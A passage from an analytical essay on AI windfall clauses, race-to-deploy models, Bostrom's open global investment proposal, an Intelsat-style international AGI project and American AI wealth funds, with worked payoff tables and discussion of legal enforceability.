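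Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues think a fair worldwide tax, if one ever exists, should replace the windfall clause. A national tax would mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collected it, so it would do little to reassure rival countries.

### Why signing early is cheap

In one example of a windfall clause, a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those payments were worth about $65 billion in 2019, so a 1 percent chance of owing them had an expected cost of about $650 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave roughly $410 million that year.

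The company would get something in return immediately, decades before any large payment. Customers might think better of it, researchers who care about ethics might prefer to work there, and governments might be less inclined to seize it.

The cost of signing rises quickly as the windfall becomes more likely. With the same yearly payments, a company that saw an even chance of such profits starting in five years would be signing away about $1.4 trillion. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues call their project time-sensitive. They also point out that managers have a duty to shareholders, so a company's willingness to sign suggests it doesn't expect a windfall soon. The companies most likely to owe money would therefore be the hardest to sign up.

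As of December 2026, no AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, but it dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

Another of OpenAI's promises, in its agreement with Microsoft, was that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over the years until the clause appeared to end in April 2026, before it had taken effect. Two companies can rewrite a contract whenever both want to. Under a windfall clause, the distributor could refuse a change, but it might accept a smaller amount if it doubted it would ever receive the full one.

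### Whether a court could collect

American managers must act in their company's interest, so shareholders might sue over such a large gift. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many big American companies are incorporated. Its courts allow reasonable donations and have used the tax code's limit on deductions, 10 percent of a company's yearly income, as a rough guide to what is reasonable. A payment of 16 percent would exceed that limit.

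They answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He eventually made over $5.3 billion from them, but they were probably reasonable pay at the time. The argument is plausible for a company that signs while a windfall is unlikely. It gets weaker as the windfall gets closer, so a promise signed late would cost more and be easier to challenge.

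Even a lawful promise can be hard to enforce. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, examines what English courts would do if a company broke its word and identifies two difficulties. First, courts ignore losses they consider too speculative, and a judge may find it outlandish that one company is about to earn 1 percent of world output until it does. Second, courts can order a company to keep its promise, but they usually won't if money would be adequate compensation, if the distributor gave nothing in exchange for the promise, or if the order would break a deal with an honest outsider.

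The company could then either pay the full amount or break the contract and risk having to pay that amount or less, plus legal fees. Breaking the contract would usually be cheaper. The student suggested that the company promise shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order the delivery of something unique. A panel of experts could also estimate the losses in place of a judge, but the company would push for experts who were sceptical about AI. The student recommended getting a barrister's opinion, and the analysis was shelved in 2023. A related post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, lists further differences between English and Delaware law that could make a clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom.

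The company might also sell its AI to a buyer who had never signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this would gain it nothing, because the sale price would count as profit under the clause. That is right if the buyer pays what the AI will eventually be worth. But if the company sold early, before the AI's value was clear, the price might be less than 1 percent of world output and the company would owe almost nothing.

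### A pledge in a race where safety costs time

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model in which rivals cut corners on safety to win a race for AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to it. The original race works like this:

1. Each company has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
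2. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
3. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster leaves everyone with 0.
4. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which they call enmity, measures how bad a rival's victory is. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

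Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. The other company can overtake by being 0.2 less safe than the leader. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, overtaking is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the other company, and losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any safer, the other company would overtake. The leader therefore wins with an AI that has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

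Now suppose every company pledges a fraction *t* of the prize to good causes. Let *d* measure how much the companies dislike those causes, where 0 means that a donation is as good as keeping the money and 1 means that it is as bad as a disaster. If there is no disaster, then:

- the winner gets (1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *d*);
- each loser gets (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*).

Both get the same value from the donation, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − *t*)*e*. The other company has less reason to overtake the leader, so the leader can be safer. The table continues the example with *d* at 0.2 and multiplies each payoff by the chance of avoiding a disaster.

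| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding a disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 16% | 46% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| All of it | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader also gains from the pledge, because it is much more likely to have a prize to share. The second row shows the amount that O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates would take from a company with profits of 5 percent of world output. Sharing that amount makes little difference to safety, but they designed the rates to spread wealth, not to slow a race.

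Companies would have reason to make a pledge under fairly broad conditions. In Bova and colleagues' main case, there are two companies that don't yet know who is ahead, and *e* is 0.5. Both gain by pledging everything if *d* is below about 0.4. This limit rises as the race gets more dangerous, for example because more companies enter or their capabilities are closer. Once the companies know who is ahead, they can still find a pledge that benefits everyone if *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a pledge. This limit is 0.71 in the example. A leader that had promised everything would want to renegotiate down to 65 percent, but it would still prefer the full pledge to none.

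However, a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the pledge only loses by signing, and that leader is the company most likely to win. The pledge also takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects signers from losing investors to a rival that keeps all its profits, but it lets one company in one country block the whole scheme.

### An equal split of the prize

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, such as the United States and China, who each have to decide when to deploy an AI that might be unsafe. Let *V* be the value of the AI, *q* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each side, and *I* the cost of deploying it. *S* is the market-share parameter, the part of the AI's value that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

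- for the side that deploys first, (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*;
- for the other side, *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

The disaster harms both sides equally, so it cancels out when a side compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*), however bad the disaster would be. But deploying is worth the risk only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*q*). Between these two values, each side deploys despite expecting a net loss, because it expects to do even worse by coming second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

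Say the AI is safe with probability 0.8, a disaster costs each side 100, and deployment costs 10.

| Share for the side that comes second | Each side rushes to deploy if the AI's value is above | Deploying is worth the risk if the AI's value is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% | never | 75 |

The suicide region disappears at a share of 40 percent. Tan gives the critical share as (1 − *q*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*), which here is 20/50. The worse the possible disaster, the closer to equal the split has to be, and if the disaster were ten times as bad, the critical share would be 49 percent.

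If the prize is split equally, neither side gains by going first. Each would prefer the other to go first, since only the first pays the cost of deployment. That might delay a useful AI, but Tan thinks it is better to delay too long than too little when too little delay might lead to ruin.

The disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one side doesn't deploy, its rival will. If both sides could wait while researchers made the AI safer, a worse disaster would be a stronger reason to wait. In RAND's race model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since RAND's players choose before the race begins and his are already in it.

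Sharing the prize may also be a useful addition to an agreement to slow down. Tan expects rivals who can monitor each other to relax while both are far from success, then sprint when one gets close, because the other is about to lose everything. If the loser got a large share, it would have less reason to sprint.

### If the winner doesn't pay

Tan treats a windfall clause as a treaty that redistributes the gains afterwards, and his equations assume that the redistribution happens. Bova and colleagues show that companies have little reason to withdraw from a pledge during the race, but the winner is more tempted to break it once the race is over. A winner that pledged 65 percent gets 0.87 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. By then the danger of a disaster has passed, so the winner no longer needs its rivals to hold back. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough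 to disrupt any lawsuit, and hope that the benefits of a pledge will motivate companies to find a way to make it credible.

An unreliable pledge still helps. If courts could make the winner pay only half the time, a 65 percent pledge would be worth about 33 percent, and the chance of avoiding a disaster would fall from 100 to 55 percent. In Tan's example, an equal split that the winner honours half the time counts as a 25 percent share, so each side rushes to deploy if the AI is worth more than 25. If the winner honours it 99 percent of the time, that threshold rises to 1,250, a hundred times what it is with no sharing. But a superintelligence could be worth thousands of times the cost of deploying it, and then even a small doubt that the winner would share could make each side rush again.

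O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest giving the distributor part ownership of the company, or access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. Both would have to be in place before the company became so powerful. A and B had the same problem earlier, when B couldn't rely on A's promise because A would soon be much stronger.

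The clause is most likely to work if a company gets rich from AI gradually, while it still needs customers, banks and the protection of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think profits are unlikely to jump straight from the first bracket to the third. An intelligence explosion might cause such a jump. It might also make a company powerful without making it profitable, for example if the company used its AI to build robots and factories for itself instead of selling anything. A government that built a superintelligence would have no profits to measure, so the clause would need another trigger.

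A clause that pays the whole world also does less to calm a race than paying the same amount to the loser. In Tan's model, each dollar the winner gives its rival narrows the gap between them by two dollars. A dollar paid into a worldwide fund narrows the gap by only one, because both sides benefit from the fund whoever pays into it. The winner would therefore have to pledge 80 percent to a worldwide fund to have the same effect as giving its rival 40 percent. The illustrative 16 percent clause would raise the point at which the rush begins from 12.5 to only about 15.

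### Money and the fear of being ruled

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their clause distributes profits but leaves control of the AI in private hands. *FHI Report*, a forum post about the proposal, presents the clause as a response to the danger that a company builds an AI mainly to benefit its shareholders and fixes those values in place permanently. The clause would help with part of that danger by giving other people some of the money, but the AI would still have the same goals.

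In Bova and colleagues' model, a pledge of the whole prize makes the companies indifferent about who wins. That is reasonable if they only mind losing the money. Suppose instead that 0.3 of the earlier enmity of 0.5 is fear of living under the rival's values, which no donation reduces. A full pledge would then raise the chance of avoiding a disaster from 40 percent to 53 percent, rather than to 100 percent. If all of the enmity were such fear, a full pledge would lower the chance to 32 percent, because the companies would fear each other as much as before but would have less to lose from a disaster after giving the prize away.

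The clause should therefore reduce conflict more in a race between companies in one country, which mostly want each other's customers, than in a race between governments. If the Chinese Communist Party expected to lose power under an American monopoly, an American company's promise to pay Chinese citizens would not reassure it. The Party might even see the payments as an attempt to win the citizens' loyalty.

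The value of money also depends on what its owners can do with it. A religious community with a large income could not build its cities on another planet if the AI's owner refused to sell it land or banned its way of life. To protect the community, the AI's owner would have to promise it secure territory and the freedom to use that territory. This would be a guaranteed share, and someone would have to enforce it. Tan's equal split makes more sense as a guaranteed share than as a payment, because he assumes that the side that comes second loses its sovereignty as well as its income.

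One advantage of cash over both remedies is that people can spend it without agreeing on anything. If the distributor paid every person the same amount, nobody would need to decide which causes were good. If it funded projects instead, its managers would choose for the whole world, and groups with different values would have a reason to fight over who managed it. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered payment in company shares, but recommended shares without votes, so their holders would profit from the AI without having any say in what it did.

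## Company shares and public wealth funds as a stake in AI

People who want part of an AI company's future profits can also buy shares in it. A shareholder already owns part of the company, while a windfall clause requires the company to hand over money later, when it may not want to. The shares rise in value with the company, so nobody has to agree on a threshold or prove that a windfall has arrived. If somebody takes the shares, the owner can go to an existing court that has experience with such cases.

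Shares work partly like a partition of resources, because each owner spends their dividends according to their own values. But a single board decides what the company's AI does and how much of the profit to pay out. The board could spend all the profit on more computers for decades, and shareholders who wanted money sooner would have to sell.

### Letting rivals buy into the winner

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) accept investors from everywhere, including rival governments. In his fullest example, a single American company called AGI Corp sells shares to the public, and any one country can own up to perhaps 20 percent. The American government can stop the company from releasing dangerous products, but promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners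 to sell their shares.

Bostrom separates profits from votes by creating several classes of share. Anyone in the world might buy class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares, with ten votes each, might go only to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI, and class C shares, with 1,000 votes each, might go to founders and other key parties. He would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but such classes can separate them almost completely. If 90 percent of the shares were class A, 9 percent class B and 1 percent class C, the class C shareholders would have about 85 percent of the votes.

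| Class | Votes per share | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

A rival government that could buy only class A shares might own a fifth of this company and have 1.7 percent of the votes.

Bostrom thinks this could still calm a race, because a rival could profit from the first AGI without building it. Investors at home and abroad would also have a personal reason to oppose anyone who tried to seize the company. Mining and oil companies do something similar in unstable countries by taking on prominent local families as partners.

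He also argues that this is fairer than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares and 0.96 for an American national project, even if every American had an equal stake.

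Foreigners already own large parts of American AI companies. By October 2026 the Japanese group SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owned about 13 percent of it, according to the news site Arab 48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026). In November the Emirati fund MGX joined the next investment round, which valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. But Japan and the United Arab Emirates are friendly with Washington, and Bostrom notes that investors from less friendly countries can get only a small, indirect stake, for example by buying SoftBank shares.

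### Property law against treaties

Bostrom argues that American property law would protect foreign shareholders better than a treaty would. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy afterward. In 1946, with the bomb built, Congress cut Britain off, and Britain had to develop its own at great expense. Congress can override even a treaty the Senate has ratified by passing a later law, and the other country can't do anything about it in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for any property it takes, and foreign owners can sue under it.

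This gives a rival less protection than it seems to. The US government can still take property if it pays for it, usually at the market price on the day of the taking. If it took a rival's 20 percent of a company worth $1.25 trillion, it would owe $250 billion. If superintelligence made the company a thousand times more valuable the next year, the rival would get none of the gain.

Bostrom acknowledges that American presidents can also freeze foreign property in an emergency. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A rival would be most likely to lose access to its shares during a crisis, when it most needed a reason to avoid conflict.

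One of Bostrom's examples shows how slowly courts can work. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, then seized the land in 1877 after prospectors found gold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that this was an illegal taking and awarded the Sioux $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land back, and the unclaimed fund has grown to about $2 billion.

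Bostrom therefore suggests physical protection as well. The company could put data centres in several countries, so that no government could seize them all. It could also build its American data centres to run only while they receive coded messages from enough shareholder countries. If they needed messages from four of nine countries, any six could shut them down by staying silent. But this would fail if the American government could remove the shutdown mechanism or run a copy of the AI on other machines.

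### Objections to open investment

Open investment would make the founders and early investors of AI companies very rich. A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid encouraging another company to join the race. By June 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion. The commenter thinks the early investors made a catastrophe more likely and shouldn't get extra influence over the universe in return.

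Bostrom replied that people who invested under the existing rules shouldn't lose their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. Taxes close to 100 percent would amount to confiscation, which his model rules out. He conceded that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thought they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives.

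Another commenter pointed out that investors lose money if they criticise the company or support regulation that would reduce its value. This could apply to governments too. A rival government that owned a fifth of AGI Corp would have less reason to sabotage it, but also less reason to insist that it slow down.

The model also depends heavily on the host government. Bostrom thinks the United States might refuse to sell its most powerful AI abroad. A rival such as China might then continue its own project even if it owned many shares and trusted Washington to respect them. He thinks ownership might make a rival's project smaller or less urgent, though it could persuade the rival to stop if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

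Tan's model gives a rough idea of how much 20 percent would achieve. In the earlier example, each side rushed to deploy an unsafe AI if it was worth more than 12.5. If the United States and China each owned 20 percent of the other's project, that threshold would rise to about 21, still below the level of about 47 above which deployment would be worth the risk. To close this gap, each would need 40 percent of the other's project, twice Bostrom's suggested limit. If China owned 20 percent of the American project and the United States owned nothing in China's, the threshold would be only about 16.

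### Votes for governments that invest

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments own the project together. He models it on Intelsat, a consortium set up in 1964 to build a satellite network. Member governments held shares, with votes roughly proportional to their investment in the system and their use of it. The United States dominated Intelsat at first but gradually lost influence. Intelsat didn't prevent rivalry, as the Soviet Union and its allies built their own system, Intersputnik.

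MacAskill would give the United States 52 percent of the equity and the other founding members 15 percent. These members would be close American allies and countries essential to making chips. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to later members and to private investors, who would get profits but no votes.

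Ordinary decisions would need a majority of votes and major ones two thirds. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone and block any major one. The founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to make major decisions without anyone else. If private investors bought all 23 percent and only the voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent of the votes, and could make major decisions alone too.

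China could join and buy shares. If every country were in good standing, China's free allocation would be about 0.9 percent. It would probably have to invest to get a board seat, which requires more than 1 percent of the investment. It is hard to see why a government that feared American domination would give up its own project for this. MacAskill presents the American majority as a concession, assuming that the project needs the United States and that the United States wouldn't accept less influence.

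In some ways, MacAskill's plan limits the United States more than Bostrom's does. Half of the project's computers would be in other founding countries, and in one variant, each founder could destroy its own chips if another broke the agreement. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from having a single project and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. He calls the proposal tentative and doesn't plan to develop it further.

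The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that Intelsat's members replaced their temporary agreements with permanent ones in 1973. But satellites didn't make any member unbeatable, whereas after AGI the United States might be much stronger than its partners and could demand better terms.

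### Public funds for one country's citizens

American politicians and companies have mostly discussed giving shares to Americans. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, as AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reported.

In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in new shares, which a seven-person commission would vote. The commission would also appoint directors in proportion to the public's stake, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5 percent of that a year would give each American about $1,000 a year, not the $1,000 a month in Reason's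 headline.

In July the press reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the American government 5 percent of the company, and that he wanted other leading AI companies to contribute similar stakes to a public fund. At OpenAI's November valuation, its 5 percent would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 per American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that each year, each person would get about $9 a year.

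President Trump has called a government stake in AI companies "almost" a partnership with the public. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund within 90 days, but they had released no details by June 2026, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). In November he said he had considered taking a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but worried about the legal problems.

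| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A policy idea without a stated size |
| Sanders's 50 percent levy | Lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first |
| 5 percent of OpenAI | No deal appears to have followed |
| A government stake in Nvidia | No terms |

The government already owns shares in other companies. In 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, a stake worth about $36 billion by April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus*. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, counted 41 such companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Cato analyst expects the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, to investigate these stakes.

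The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI and appoints its directors, isn't tied to one country's citizens in the same way. It received about 26 percent of the company in the October 2025 reorganisation. If it bought none of the shares in the $122 billion round in March 2026, its stake fell to about 22 percent, worth roughly $275 billion in November. Its mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, but its board decides what that means. People in other countries can't vote for the board or demand a payment.

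### What these funds do for a foreign rival

Like a national tax, a fund that pays only Americans would do little to reassure China. It might even make the race worse, because American voters would receive larger payments if American companies won and might oppose a slowdown that reduced those payments.

Sanders's levy would also take wealth from foreign investors. A company can give the public half of its shares by issuing it as many new shares as already exist, which halves each existing shareholder's portion. SoftBank's 13 percent of OpenAI would become 6.5 percent, a loss of about $81 billion at November's valuation. Foreign governments would then have less reason to trust Bostrom's plan.

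Money has also moved from China to the United States. Under an American rule from January 2026, the US government receives part of the proceeds from certain sales of AI chips to China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

These funds could do more to reduce conflict within the United States. Bostrom warns that a company with enormous profits and few employees would be an obvious target for nationalisation, especially if people blamed it for taking their jobs. Citizens who owned part of it might be less eager for the government to seize it. But a government that owned shares would profit from the companies it regulates. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

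### Shares after superintelligence

Bostrom intends open investment mainly for the period before full superintelligence. He hopes it would reduce conflict during that period and spread influence more widely at the start of the next. After that, he thinks people may need new forms of government.

Bostrom also considers whether anyone would need many shares. If one generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent of them, each person alive today could have about ten solar systems, which would be plenty for people with satiable values. But a frightened government might not be confident enough in such a future to rely on it, and Bostrom thinks shares it already owned might reassure it more.

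Shares would do less to satisfy a government with linear values. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, a government that owns 20 percent of the prize will still fight if its chance of winning is above 25 percent. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will respect its shares, it will fight if its chance of winning is above 12.5 percent.

Courts and police protect shareholders today, and investors can lobby politicians who need their support. A superintelligence could make its controllers independent of all these groups. The controllers could then cancel the shares, or keep them valid and never pay a dividend.

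The companies could reduce this danger by building their AIs to recognise the shareholder register and refuse orders to ignore it, much like the treaties written into AIs. This would work only if shareholders could check it in time. The shareholders would also need to agree on what a share entitled them to once there was little left to buy, such as a fixed part of the galaxies.
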